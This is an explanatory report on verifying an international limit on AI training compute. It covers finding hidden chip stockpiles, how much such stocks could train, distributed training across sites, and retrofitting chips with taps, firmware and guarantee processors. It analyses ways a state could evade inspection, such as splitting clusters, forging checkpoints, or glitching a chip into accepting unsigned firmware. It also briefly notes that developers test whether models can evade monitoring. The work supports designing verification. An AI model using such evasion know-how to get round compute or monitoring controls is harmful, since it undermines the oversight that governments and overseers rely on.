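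Whistleblowers are rated more useful than interviews for foreign inspections, but the order reverses for domestic searches, where interviews are very useful for finding clusters of 100 or more and whistleblowers are only somewhat useful. Scher and colleagues explain that whistleblowers matter more to foreign inspectors because they can provide information the inspectors could not get any other way. A government can question anyone on its own territory, while foreign inspectors would conduct only a few interviews as spot checks.

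The sources disagree most clearly about power monitoring. Scher and colleagues think it is very useful for finding another state's undeclared data centers at a scale of 10,000 H100-equivalents, partly because electricity data is less sensitive than other intelligence and so easier to share. Koopmanschap and Barten think too many other users draw 10 MW for a load of that size to identify an AI site, and they note that the data has to come from utilities. A rival would therefore depend on data from companies controlled by the state it suspects. Koopmanschap and Barten do see value in comparing power records with images, since a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of power.

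### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should concentrate on the chips. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000, which uses about as much power as 5,500 American homes. If developers can split one training run among 20 such clusters, the run could use 100,000 chips without any site being large enough to stand out. They expect a determined state to accept the extra cost, even if it came to 30 per cent.

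They give two other reasons for starting with chips rather than buildings, though they still recommend watching data centre construction. More than 80 per cent of data centre power goes to work other than AI, so inspectors who started with buildings would spend most of their time in the wrong ones, including some that run classified government networks. The factories that make advanced chips are also few enough to monitor.

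Tracking chips from the factory works less well for legacy chips, which have already left it and can be traced only by reconstructing past sales from incomplete records. A search for data centers does not depend on those records, so it could find smuggled chips that no record links to their current owner.

The AI Futures Project is much more optimistic. Plan A, its 2026 proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China, relies on both methods, and the project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the plan, most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and most of the rest can be traced through customer records. Rodriguez and Cox, who also describe the plan, say that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments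 could declare.

The 99 per cent figure describes where owners keep their chips now, when most have no reason to hide them. It does not measure how many chips a state could move or withhold before signing an agreement. The 98.5 per cent figure is a forecast that assumes access to company records. Even if it is right, the remaining 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Koopmanschap and Barten's count, and more of today's larger stock. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* gives the project's median estimate for a secret programme as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection.

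Splitting a hidden stock among small sites makes each one harder to find, but gives searchers more sites to find. Suppose a state spreads 100,000 chips evenly over 20 sites, and each site has an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery. The chance that searchers find at least one is 64 per cent, but it drops to 18 per cent if each site's chance is 1 per cent. One discovery would prove a violation, but the other 95,000 chips would stay hidden unless staff or records at the first site led inspectors to them.

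## What an undeclared stockpile could train

Chips that searchers miss threaten a training limit only if they could complete a run that the limit forbids. That depends on how many chips there are, how low the limit is and how good the owner's training methods are.

### From chips to days

The time that a set of chips needs to reach a limit is

time = training threshold ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

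Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent for H100s working with 8-bit numbers, which they call realistic but optimistic. The H100's peak at that precision is about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so each chip achieves about 10^15. At that rate, 1,000 H100s perform 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days.

| H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
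|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 116 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

The shortest training times are theoretical. Each update to the weights must finish before the next can start, so a developer could not complete a useful run in 17 minutes by adding chips.

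### How the limit decides whether hidden chips matter

The main proposals would ban training runs above strict limits, which differ between proposals by a factor of 1,000. Koopmanschap and Barten list these limits.

| Proposal | Strict limit on one run | H100s that reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 32 |
| Al Ramiah and co-authors | 10^25 FLOP | 317 |
| Miotti and co-authors | 10^27 FLOP | 31,700 |
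| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 31,700 |

Suppose a government declares all its AI chips except 2,000 H100s at a secret site. Those H100s could exceed a training limit of 10^24 FLOP in six days or one of 10^25 in two months, but they would need 16 years to reach 10^27. With today's training methods, hiding them would be an emergency under a treaty with a low limit but close to harmless under one that set the limit at 10^27.

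The last column also shows how accurate chip accounts would need to be. If a hidden site could run for a year before anyone found it, the accounts would have to rule out 31,700 missing chips even under the loosest limit, or 0.16 per cent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Koopmanschap and Barten's count. An error of 2 per cent in the production total, which would be good for public data, is about 400,000 H100-equivalents, and no set of accounts could rule out a gap as small as 32 chips.

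Counting chips is therefore not enough to enforce any of these limits, and states would also have to search for buildings that could house undeclared chips. Satellites can probably find a site of 10,000 chips if nobody is hiding it. They might miss a cluster of 5,000, which could exceed 10^25 FLOP in about three weeks but would need more than six years to reach 10^27.

Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals also cap the speed of a cluster, Miotti's at 10^19 FLOP per second and Aguirre's at 10^20. A cluster at Miotti's cap would take a little over three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and one at Aguirre's cap would take 116 days. The caps give inspectors time to react if a declared cluster is misused, but the owner of a cluster that inspectors don't know about can ignore the caps.

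A hidden project could also start from an existing model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have published the weights of many of them. Their draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that existed before the agreement. A thousand H100s would reach that limit in 28 hours. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft leaves unmonitored, would take 72 days.

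Further training can improve a model a great deal. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports figures from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 against 137 for GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. The differences came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from being scored on tasks. The scores do not show how much computation that stage took, so a negotiator cannot use them to judge whether 10^23 is the right limit for it.

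### What recent models needed

For years developers kept secret how much computation their strongest models used, so outsiders could only guess. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some took considerably less, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

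Ten thousand H100s could do that much computation in about four months. None of these models would have broken a limit of 10^27 FLOP, which is the easiest to verify. Limits of 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP would have covered more of them, but hidden chips are a much bigger problem at those levels. McCandlish said that since June, Anthropic has wanted regulators to lower the threshold for covering large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. That threshold would trigger domestic oversight, not a ban, so it can be low without anyone having to prove that a rival has no hidden chips.

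A hidden project with the same amount of computation as Anthropic would not necessarily match it. McCandlish thinks the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, and much of its method is secret. Openly released models are a better guide to what an outsider could reproduce. Scher and colleagues cite about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. A thousand H100s could match those totals in 35, 46 and 58 days, respectively.

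### Corrections for a real stockpile

A hidden stock would probably be slower than these figures suggest, because its owner would have collected a mixture of chips over several years. A total in H100-equivalents is accurate only if every chip can be fully used. In ordinary training all the chips finish an update together, so if each gets an equal share of the work, the fast ones wait for the slow ones. For example, 5,000 H100s and 5,000 chips of half the speed count as 7,500 H100-equivalents and could perform 10^26 FLOP in 154 days. With equal shares they would need 231 days, as long as the H100s would take alone. Giving the slower chips less work recovers the loss, but it takes more engineering, and a chip with too little memory may not be able to hold its share.

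Older chips also use more electricity for the same work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. On those figures, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 36 gigawatt-hours on H100s and about four times as much on chips three years older. The extra electricity use would make the site easier to notice or force the owner to run fewer chips at once.

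When a chip fails during a training run, the others usually have to stop and return to the last saved copy of the weights. Suppose each chip fails once in five years and each failure sets the run back half an hour. A run on 1,000 chips would lose about 1 per cent of its time, and a run on 10,000 would lose about 11 per cent. With 100,000 chips there would be about 55 failures a day, and the run would make no progress unless the owner had spare chips and a faster way to recover.

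Developers also spend computation on experiments before the final run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this model, a hidden team as large and able as a leading laboratory's, but with 1 per cent of its research compute, would progress at about an eighth of its speed. The exponents are one forecaster's assumption, and nobody has measured them for a secret project. Still, having less compute plausibly slows research, which suggests that a small hidden stock is better suited to repeating known methods than to discovering new ones. Some experiments would also count towards the limit, since Scher and colleagues' definition of a training run includes large searches over training settings.

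The corrections add up as follows for 10,000 H100s and a run of 10^26 FLOP. The assumptions are illustrative.

| Added assumption | Total time |
|---|---|
| None | 116 days |
| Splitting the run between distant sites costs 30 per cent more | 150 days |
| Failures take 11 per cent of the time | 170 days |
| Experiments use as much computation as the final run | 340 days |
| The chips work with 16-bit numbers, at half the speed | 680 days |

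Together they make the project about six times slower, which matters much more for a stock near the edge of a limit than for a large one. The slowdown raises the stock needed to reach 10^27 FLOP within a year from 31,700 H100s to about 190,000, still less than half of the 400,000 that a 2 per cent error could conceal. Hidden chips may also matter more than these estimates suggest if declared chips do part of the training, which is why Baker and colleagues treat hidden and declared chips as connected problems.

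### Training across distant sites

The 30 per cent in the table is a guess about how well developers can train one model in several places. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training, in which one developer links several clusters, from decentralised training, in which many volunteers contribute hardware. Policy debates often confuse the two. A state with a hidden stock would use distributed training. Kryś and colleagues warn that both kinds could make training harder to detect and shut down.

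The difficulty is communication. After every update, the sites have to combine their results, which in the simplest case means sending one number for each weight. For a model with 10 billion weights, at two bytes each, that is 20 gigabytes, or 160 seconds over a line of 1 gigabit per second. If the chips need 30 seconds to compute an update, they spend most of their time waiting. Newer methods let each site make many updates to its own copy of the model before the sites combine them. The share of time spent computing is then

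(updates between exchanges × time per update) ÷ (updates between exchanges × time per update + time per exchange)

The share is 16 per cent with an exchange after every update and 95 per cent with an exchange after every 100. For a larger model, with a trillion weights, each exchange takes more than four hours over the same line, and the share falls back to 16 per cent even with 100 updates between exchanges. A line a hundred times faster would bring it back to 95 per cent, and a government could arrange such lines between its sites more easily than a group of volunteers.

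High utilisation does not guarantee equal progress, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* describes how developers can send less data in each exchange by rounding the numbers more coarsely or sending only the largest changes. Both methods make the updates less accurate, so sites commonly store what they left out and add it to a later exchange. Researchers have combined the two methods to fine-tune models with up to 20 billion weights. Covenant72B, a decentralised run by the company Covenant AI, uses a newer variant (the name refers to 72 billion weights).

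*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites start-ups that had trained models of up to 10 billion weights from scratch across continents. A common rule is that training takes six FLOP per weight per token, where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. If each model had been trained on a trillion tokens, a 10-billion-weight model would have taken 6 × 10^22 FLOP and a 72-billion-weight model about 4 × 10^23. Both totals are below the strictest proposed limit, and the larger is less than 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP.

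These public projects show that training over ordinary internet lines works at a modest scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* acknowledges that it is unclear whether such training can keep up with the frontier, but also warns that frontier runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade. A state with a few sites of several thousand chips and fast private lines has an easier task than start-ups that borrow hardware around the world, so it could do at least as much as these projects have.

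Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that each data centre in a split run would still be too big to keep secret, and that so few companies own enough chips that governments can easily watch their purchases. Both points hold best for very large runs. A state would need about 41,000 H100s to perform 10^27 FLOP in a year with a 30 per cent penalty. Spread over 20 sites, that is about 2,000 chips drawing two to three megawatts at each, which is too small for satellites to pick out reliably. Monitoring purchases would also miss chips that changed hands before the monitoring began.

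Scher and colleagues try to block the use of many small sites by limiting memory as well as speed. Under the methods above, each site needs enough memory for a full copy of the model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total. At 16 bytes per weight, a common rule of thumb for training, they could hold a model of at most 80 billion weights. The memory limit would therefore restrict the size of model an owner could train across unmonitored sites, however many the owner connected.

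### What better methods add to a fixed stock

A stock that cannot grow still becomes more useful as algorithms improve. Estimates of how quickly differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

Scher and colleagues rely on Ho and colleagues' 2024 finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) notes that this estimate uses data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pretraining. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put the fall at about sixfold a year. MIRI's paper, which uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, estimates a 16- to 60-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a level that another model has already reached.

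| Estimate | Yearly factor | H100s that match today's 10,000 after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 3,300 | 1,100 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1,700 | 280 |
| MIRI, low end | 16 | 630 | 39 |
| MIRI, high end | 60 | 170 | 3 |

MIRI's measure is the closest match for a hidden project, which would be trying to catch up. But some of that catching up may come from training small models on the answers of stronger ones, and an agreement that stopped new frontier models would cut off that supply. The measure also implies that three chips could repeat a frontier run two years from now, which is hard to believe. The sixfold estimate is a more cautious basis for planning, but even that would cancel all the corrections for distant sites, failures, experiments and 16-bit arithmetic within about a year.

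Algorithmic progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of average progress. A similar discovery after an agreement began could make a hidden stockpile dangerous before anyone revised the limit.

A small stock may gain less from better algorithms than the averages imply. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little or not at all in small runs and more in large ones. In an invented example, a technique saves 10 per cent at 10^20 FLOP and makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If real improvements behave like that, a leading laboratory's methods for runs of 10^26 FLOP would be worth less to a project limited to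 10^24. The effect would protect limits near 10^24 more than limits near 10^27, where a hidden run would be large enough to benefit.

An agreement might also slow algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this progress as a result of investment in computation. In the model, the growth of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete, has to be proportional to the growth of computation, so a limit that slowed the growth of computation would also slow the growth of the time horizon. This result depends on the assumption that software alone cannot produce rapid improvement. McCandlish expects something closer to rapid software improvement, with progress speeding up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. Because of this possibility, Scher and colleagues would restrict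 research as well as training. Otherwise, they expect ordinary consumer computers to become dangerous eventually, and monitoring data centres would then no longer be enough.

### A moving frontier or a fixed danger level

Aarne and Petrie's case for tolerating some unregistered chips rests on the lead that monitored developers would have for building defences. The length of that lead follows from the gap in computation and the pace of algorithmic progress:

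lead in years = log(frontier run ÷ hidden run) ÷ log(yearly factor)

If monitored developers train with 10^27 FLOP and a hidden project with 10^25, the monitored developers use 100 times as much compute. Their lead is 4.2 years if new methods make training 3 times as efficient each year, 2.6 years if 6 times and 1.1 years if 60 times. These figures assume that the hidden project learns each new method at the same time as everyone else, and the lead is longer if it learns them late.

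A lead of two or three years could be enough to find and repair weaknesses in software before a hidden project's model could exploit them. It helps much less against threats that have no good defence. Scher and colleagues think some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, will favour the attacker however long defenders prepare. They also argue that even where defence eventually wins, it may come too late. If they are right, it matters how much computation a dangerous system needs in absolute terms, and whether a hidden stock could supply it.

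The type of agreement matters as much as the balance between attack and defence. Aarne and Petrie's argument assumes that the frontier keeps moving. Under a halt, monitored developers would stay where they were, while a hidden project with access to better methods would keep improving. If it improved sixfold a year, it would close a hundredfold gap in 2.6 years and then overtake the systems that the agreement had frozen. Scher and colleagues propose a halt that could last for decades, so monitored developers could not rely on their lead, even if defence were easy. Aarne and Petrie's argument applies to a treaty that slows development or sets conditions on it, but gives no reason to tolerate hidden chips under a halt.

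Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss ignores reinforcement learning. Anthropic prefers to combine placing outside evaluators in the laboratories with testing what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work on new systems AI does. These measures track danger better than a FLOP count, but they all require the developer to let someone examine the model, so rivals would still have only an estimate of an undeclared project's computation.

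The AI Futures Project's Plan A depends on the same comparison. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) describes the plan's reasoning as being that governments can safely publish algorithmic advances because they will be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. The commenter fears that Anthropic's figures have already undermined this. Another user replied that it depends on how much computation dangerous capabilities need. That user, an outsider, guessed that an earlier top Claude model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods need a third as much, so a model of the same level would now take 10^26 FLOP. If both guesses are right, 10,000 hidden H100s would need between four months and nearly two years to train one, depending on how many of the corrections apply.

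Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a treaty meant to hold AI capability at a fixed level would have to lower its compute limit as training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach that level fell sixfold each year, a limit of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^26 after one year and 2.8 × 10^25 after two. The number of hidden H100s that could reach the limit in a year would shrink from 31,700 to 5,300 and then to about 880. A single search at the start of the agreement, designed to find stockpiles of 31,700 chips, would miss smaller ones that could exceed the later limits, so inspectors would have to search again for ever smaller stockpiles.

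## Monitoring chips that were built without governance hardware

A state that declares all its chips could still use them for a forbidden training run. Ten thousand H100s in a declared data centre would reach 10^25 FLOP in 12 days. But inspectors know where declared chips are, so they can visit them, attach equipment to them or switch them off. The difficulty is learning what the chips have computed without exposing the owner's models, data and code.

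### Security features on current chips

Nvidia's H100 already has three features that could help with monitoring. Secure boot checks each time the chip starts that its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) carries the manufacturer's digital signature. Confidential computing lets the chip work on encrypted data that the machine's operator cannot read. It also lets the chip sign a statement of which program processed the data. Performance counters record operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic over the chip's links.

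With secure boot and confidential computing, a chip could sign a certificate for each job that identifies the code and data it used. Baker and colleagues consider this the most direct view an inspector could get, since with every other method inspectors must infer a chip's work from outside. In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, the UK's AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety tests on a model without exposing it.

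Baker and colleagues doubt that the chips' existing security features would withstand a state. Hardware security has a poor record even against weak attackers. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. The experts Baker and colleagues interviewed wanted AI chips to have a region dedicated to security, which Nvidia's chips lack. A state also controls the building that houses the chips, can take chips apart in a laboratory, and may control the company that designed them. If it finds a flaw in the silicon, the manufacturer usually cannot repair it. Baker and colleagues accept that the existing features might prove good enough but would not rely on them.

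The performance counters are even weaker. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari calls them the cheapest way to measure computation but the least secure, because Nvidia built them for debugging and anyone who controls the firmware can access them. Ansari would use them for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate.

### New firmware for old chips

An owner could install new firmware on a chip without changing any hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes firmware that would stop a chip unless it regularly received a new authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. The regulator could withhold the next authorisation until the owner's records passed an audit. The chip would also need to reject older firmware, or the owner could reinstall the previous version. At a declared site, inspectors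 could watch the installation so that the owner could not secretly skip the update.

Secure boot makes a chip accept only firmware signed by its manufacturer. Nvidia would have to sign any monitoring update for its chips, and Huawei would have to sign any for its Ascends, so American inspectors would rely on Huawei to restrain Chinese data centres. Baker and colleagues think a manufacturer might be able to transfer the power to approve firmware to the inspecting side. Even then, an attacker with access to the circuit board could disturb the voltage while the chip checks the signature. Petrie and Aarne warn that a chip without protection against this may accept unsigned firmware.

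### Taps on the network

Monitoring equipment outside the chip avoids some of these problems because inspectors do not have to trust the chip. A network tap, for example, copies the data passing through a cable. Stock exchanges and telecoms companies already use taps, but an AI developer would not let a rival state read its traffic.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Naci, 2026), a working draft posted to attract criticism, proposes a way around this. The tap computes a hash of each block of traffic, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about the contents but changes if anyone alters them. The owner keeps the traffic, and only the hashes leave the building. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the owner has to feed the matching data into sealed computers inside the data centre, which check the data against the hashes, repeat the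 computation and report whether the results match.

Each side supplies its own sealed computers, a third party supplies another set, and no result leaves until all three sets agree. The design therefore does not need a chip that both states trust. Naci considers such a chip unrealistic because arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

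Random checks can give strong assurance about the share of work an owner has misreported. If 1,000 checks all come back clean, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that the owner misreported no more than 0.3 per cent of the work, by the same formula as for Clymer's satellite classifier. After 10,000 clean checks, the figure falls to 0.03 per cent, and both results hold whether the owner has a thousand chips or a million. A training limit, however, is an absolute amount of computation. In a fleet of a million H100s, 0.3 per cent is 3,000 chips, which could reach 10^25 FLOP in 39 days. To rule out the same amount of misreported computation, inspectors would have to make more checks as the fleet grew.

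Naci's draft suits chips that run finished models better than chips that train new ones. It would put taps around groups of a few hundred chips, where text goes in and out over a fairly slow link. In training, chips exchange far more data, so inspectors would have to draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap its fastest internal links. Baker and colleagues say that tapping all the traffic between chips would mean redesigning proprietary parts, some of which come in the same package as the chip. Taps further out capture less, and inspectors can't use them to read encrypted traffic unless the owner shares the key.

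Naci suggests an optional memory test to go with the taps. Inspectors fill a machine's memory with random numbers, leaving no room for a hidden model, and then request randomly chosen pieces back within a deadline. Reading local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. The test would interrupt a group of chips for tens of minutes, or hours if it included their disks. Naci knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish the two response times.

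In mid-2026 the engineering firm Amodo Design was running early experiments on wiping memory and studying whether simple optical splitters would work on the fastest links. Other researchers have published designs for taps that need no jointly trusted processor. Naci's complete system was still only a design. One commenter pointed out that it would fail if a government could build data centres without inspectors knowing. Naci agreed, but treated that as a separate problem.

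### Re-running declared work

Inspectors can also test an owner's account of a training run by repeating part of it. The owner hands over the code, the data and copies of the weights saved at intervals. Inspectors pick an interval at random, start from the saved copy at its beginning, repeat the updates and compare the result with the next saved copy. Repeating a few intervals takes far less computation than repeating the whole run.

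The comparison is awkward because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Naci's research exactly reproduced the output of a model with about 4 billion weights by recording details such as the chip type, the software versions and the number of requests the chip handled together. A commenter objected that a single unpredictable component spoils the match, and that developers would have to freeze their software or recheck it with every update. Naci replied that exact repetition is already normal when chips run finished models. The commenter accepted this but maintained that training is harder. Elsewhere, Naci suggested starting with finished models and auditing newly trained ones afterwards until the checks on training were ready.

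An owner might also forge saved copies that pass the test without having done the training, so inspectors need further checks. They also need somewhere to run the tests. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster" in which the inspecting state supplies and guards the computers, while the inspected state controls everything that leaves the room. If the job ran on the inspected state's own chips, an inspector who used the same type would have to worry that the design had been sabotaged. One expert they interviewed estimated that imitating an AI chip on other hardware instead would cost around 10,000 times the normal amount.

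Re-running jobs checks only those that an owner has declared, so the owner could truthfully report one run and use the remaining time for an undeclared one.

### Measuring power

To find the remaining time, inspectors can compare a data centre's electricity use with what its declared jobs should have needed. Baker and colleagues would look for chips that use more power than their declared work requires, jobs that take suspiciously long, and power or temperature patterns that do not fit the declared type of work. The sensors this requires are simple, and technicians could attach them to existing racks.

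The calculation depends on how efficiently the declared jobs could have run. Suppose an owner says a job achieved 30 per cent of the chips' peak speed, when good engineers would have reached 50 per cent. The owner could then have finished the job in 60 per cent of the declared time and used the other 40 per cent for something else. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable speed as an unsolved problem.

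Inspectors who can account for most of the computation at a large site could still miss violations. If they accounted for 95 per cent of the computation on 100,000 H100s, the rest would equal the work of 5,000 chips, a serious gap under a limit of 10^25 FLOP but a minor one under 10^27. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend outside sensors for agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computation, probably in their early years, before better algorithms make that share dangerous.

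Some researchers hope to detect AI training from its power use and data traffic. Ansari reports that classifiers identified training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but only in cooperative settings. No one has systematically tested them against owners who disguise their work, or published how often power readings alone give a false alarm. Scher and Thiergart expect the method to be difficult to use against a state, though temporary access to the owner's code would help inspectors calibrate it.

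Baker and colleagues think that keeping measurement errors small might require a sensor or tap for every data-centre chip, which would mean millions of devices. One device per rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

### An added guarantee processor

Aarne and Petrie's flexHEG, a security processor sealed in a case with the AI chip, would be easiest to trust if manufacturers built it in. Petrie and Aarne also examine ways to add one to a chip already in service. The simplest is a separate device that measures the chip from outside, and an existing prototype measures power use this way. Such a device has roughly the same limits as any other power sensor.

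A device inside the server could collect more information. Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging one into a spare expansion slot and letting it read the chip's memory, which Nvidia's hardware allows other companies' devices to do. But confidential computing, the feature that protects the owner's secrets, currently blocks this access, so Nvidia would have to modify it before the two could be used together. A sophisticated owner might also intercept the readings and replace them before they reach the device.

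Petrie and Aarne's strongest retrofit replaces the network interface controller, the part that connects the server to the cluster's network. All data entering or leaving the server would then pass through the guarantee processor, which could block forbidden connections as well as record them. They think a third party might be able to build this without the chip manufacturer's help. According to Ansari, nobody has published how much performance the chips would lose if a security processor handled all their traffic.

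The case matters as much as the guarantee processor. If inspectors only want to know what a chip has done, a tamper-evident case, which shows whether someone has opened it, is enough, because they can examine a random sample. To enforce a promise about future use, the case would have to disable the chip permanently during an attack, because the owner could otherwise break the processor openly and carry on training. A retrofitted processor is also easier to separate from the chip than one built into it, and a sealed case makes ordinary repairs harder.

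### Limits on the links between servers

Inspectors could make it hard for chips to train large models instead of observing what the chips do. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside. The chips could still run a finished model, because users' questions and the model's answers are short pieces of text that slow links can carry. Training across several groups would be impractical, because the groups could not exchange updates to the weights quickly enough.

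An outside link that carries 1 megabyte a second can send a few hundred thousand word fragments in that time. At two bytes per weight, sending an update over the same link would take five and a half hours for a model with 10 billion weights and 23 days for one with a trillion.

Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising methods because it needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code. But inspectors would have to watch the cables, and developers have become better at training with less communication. If they compressed an update a hundredfold, sending it for the smaller model would take 200 seconds. A group of chips can also train a model on its own. At the speeds used above, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, so under the strictest proposed limit each group could have no more than about 32 chips. Honest owners could not use their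 chips for large training runs, including any that an agreement permitted.

### Cameras, resident inspectors and cutting the power

Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they had access to the buildings. The IAEA has used tamper-evident cameras for decades, and most data centres already have security cameras. Inspectors could confirm that declared chips stay where they are, that nobody rewires the network and that nobody opens a sealed server. A resident inspector cannot easily see whether a rack of chips is training a model or answering questions, so inspectors are mainly useful for protecting other equipment from tampering. To ease owners' fear of spying, Baker and colleagues suggest that the owners' staff accompany inspectors, as in nuclear arms control.

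Almost all the retrofits depend on this physical access. Naci assumes continuous monitoring of the cables and of everyone who enters a data centre, with sensors for suspicious radio or sound signals, because an owner might try to bypass the tapped network to communicate with the chips.

If inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing, they can cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten trust this fallback most. Electricians would disconnect the supply, seal the switches, remove the backup generators and batteries, and leave a meter on the incoming cable. Chips cannot compute without electricity, so inspectors would not have to interpret code or power signatures. They would still need cameras and occasional counts to check that nobody had moved the chips to another building.

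A closed data centre may need some power for lights, alarms and the inspectors' equipment. Just 1 per cent of a 10-megawatt site's supply would run about 100 H100s, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in 116 days. To prevent this, inspectors could meter the lighting separately and check that the server rooms had no supply. The owner's loss of income while the power is off is harder to avoid, so states might prefer to cut power only at sites where other checks have failed.

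### What it costs to refit or replace the stock

Baker and colleagues warn that chips with flawed security features might need replacing. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s, about the number of data-centre processors Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. At that price, replacing all 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Koopmanschap and Barten's count would cost about $600 billion, though newer chips would probably provide the same computing power for less.

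Retrofits should cost much less, but the available figures are targets. Naci thinks governments and companies would accept a system costing less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Petrie and Aarne guess developers would tolerate an extra 1 or 2 per cent ordinarily, 5 per cent to satisfy regulations and 20 per cent with strong political backing. Five per cent of the cost of the 4 million H100s is $6 billion.

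| Approach | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Available at once, given access, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Taps and sealed computers made from existing parts | Weeks or months to deploy, as a design goal of Naci |
| One version of a retrofitted guarantee processor | Less than two years to design and test, according to Scher and Thiergart, followed by installation |
| Guarantee hardware built into new chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier, according to Petrie and Aarne |
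| Meters inside new chips that count FLOP | 18 months to 4 years of development and 4 more to spread, according to an estimate cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |

The timelines for new hardware start when manufacturers begin serious work, so each year of delay before an agreement adds a year to the wait afterwards. The timelines end when chips with the new hardware would dominate frontier development, but older chips could still train models below the frontier.

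### American bills on tracking chips

The United States may soon require location checks on some AI chips to stop smuggling to China, a purpose unrelated to a training limit. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) in May 2025, and it has a companion bill in the Senate, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026).

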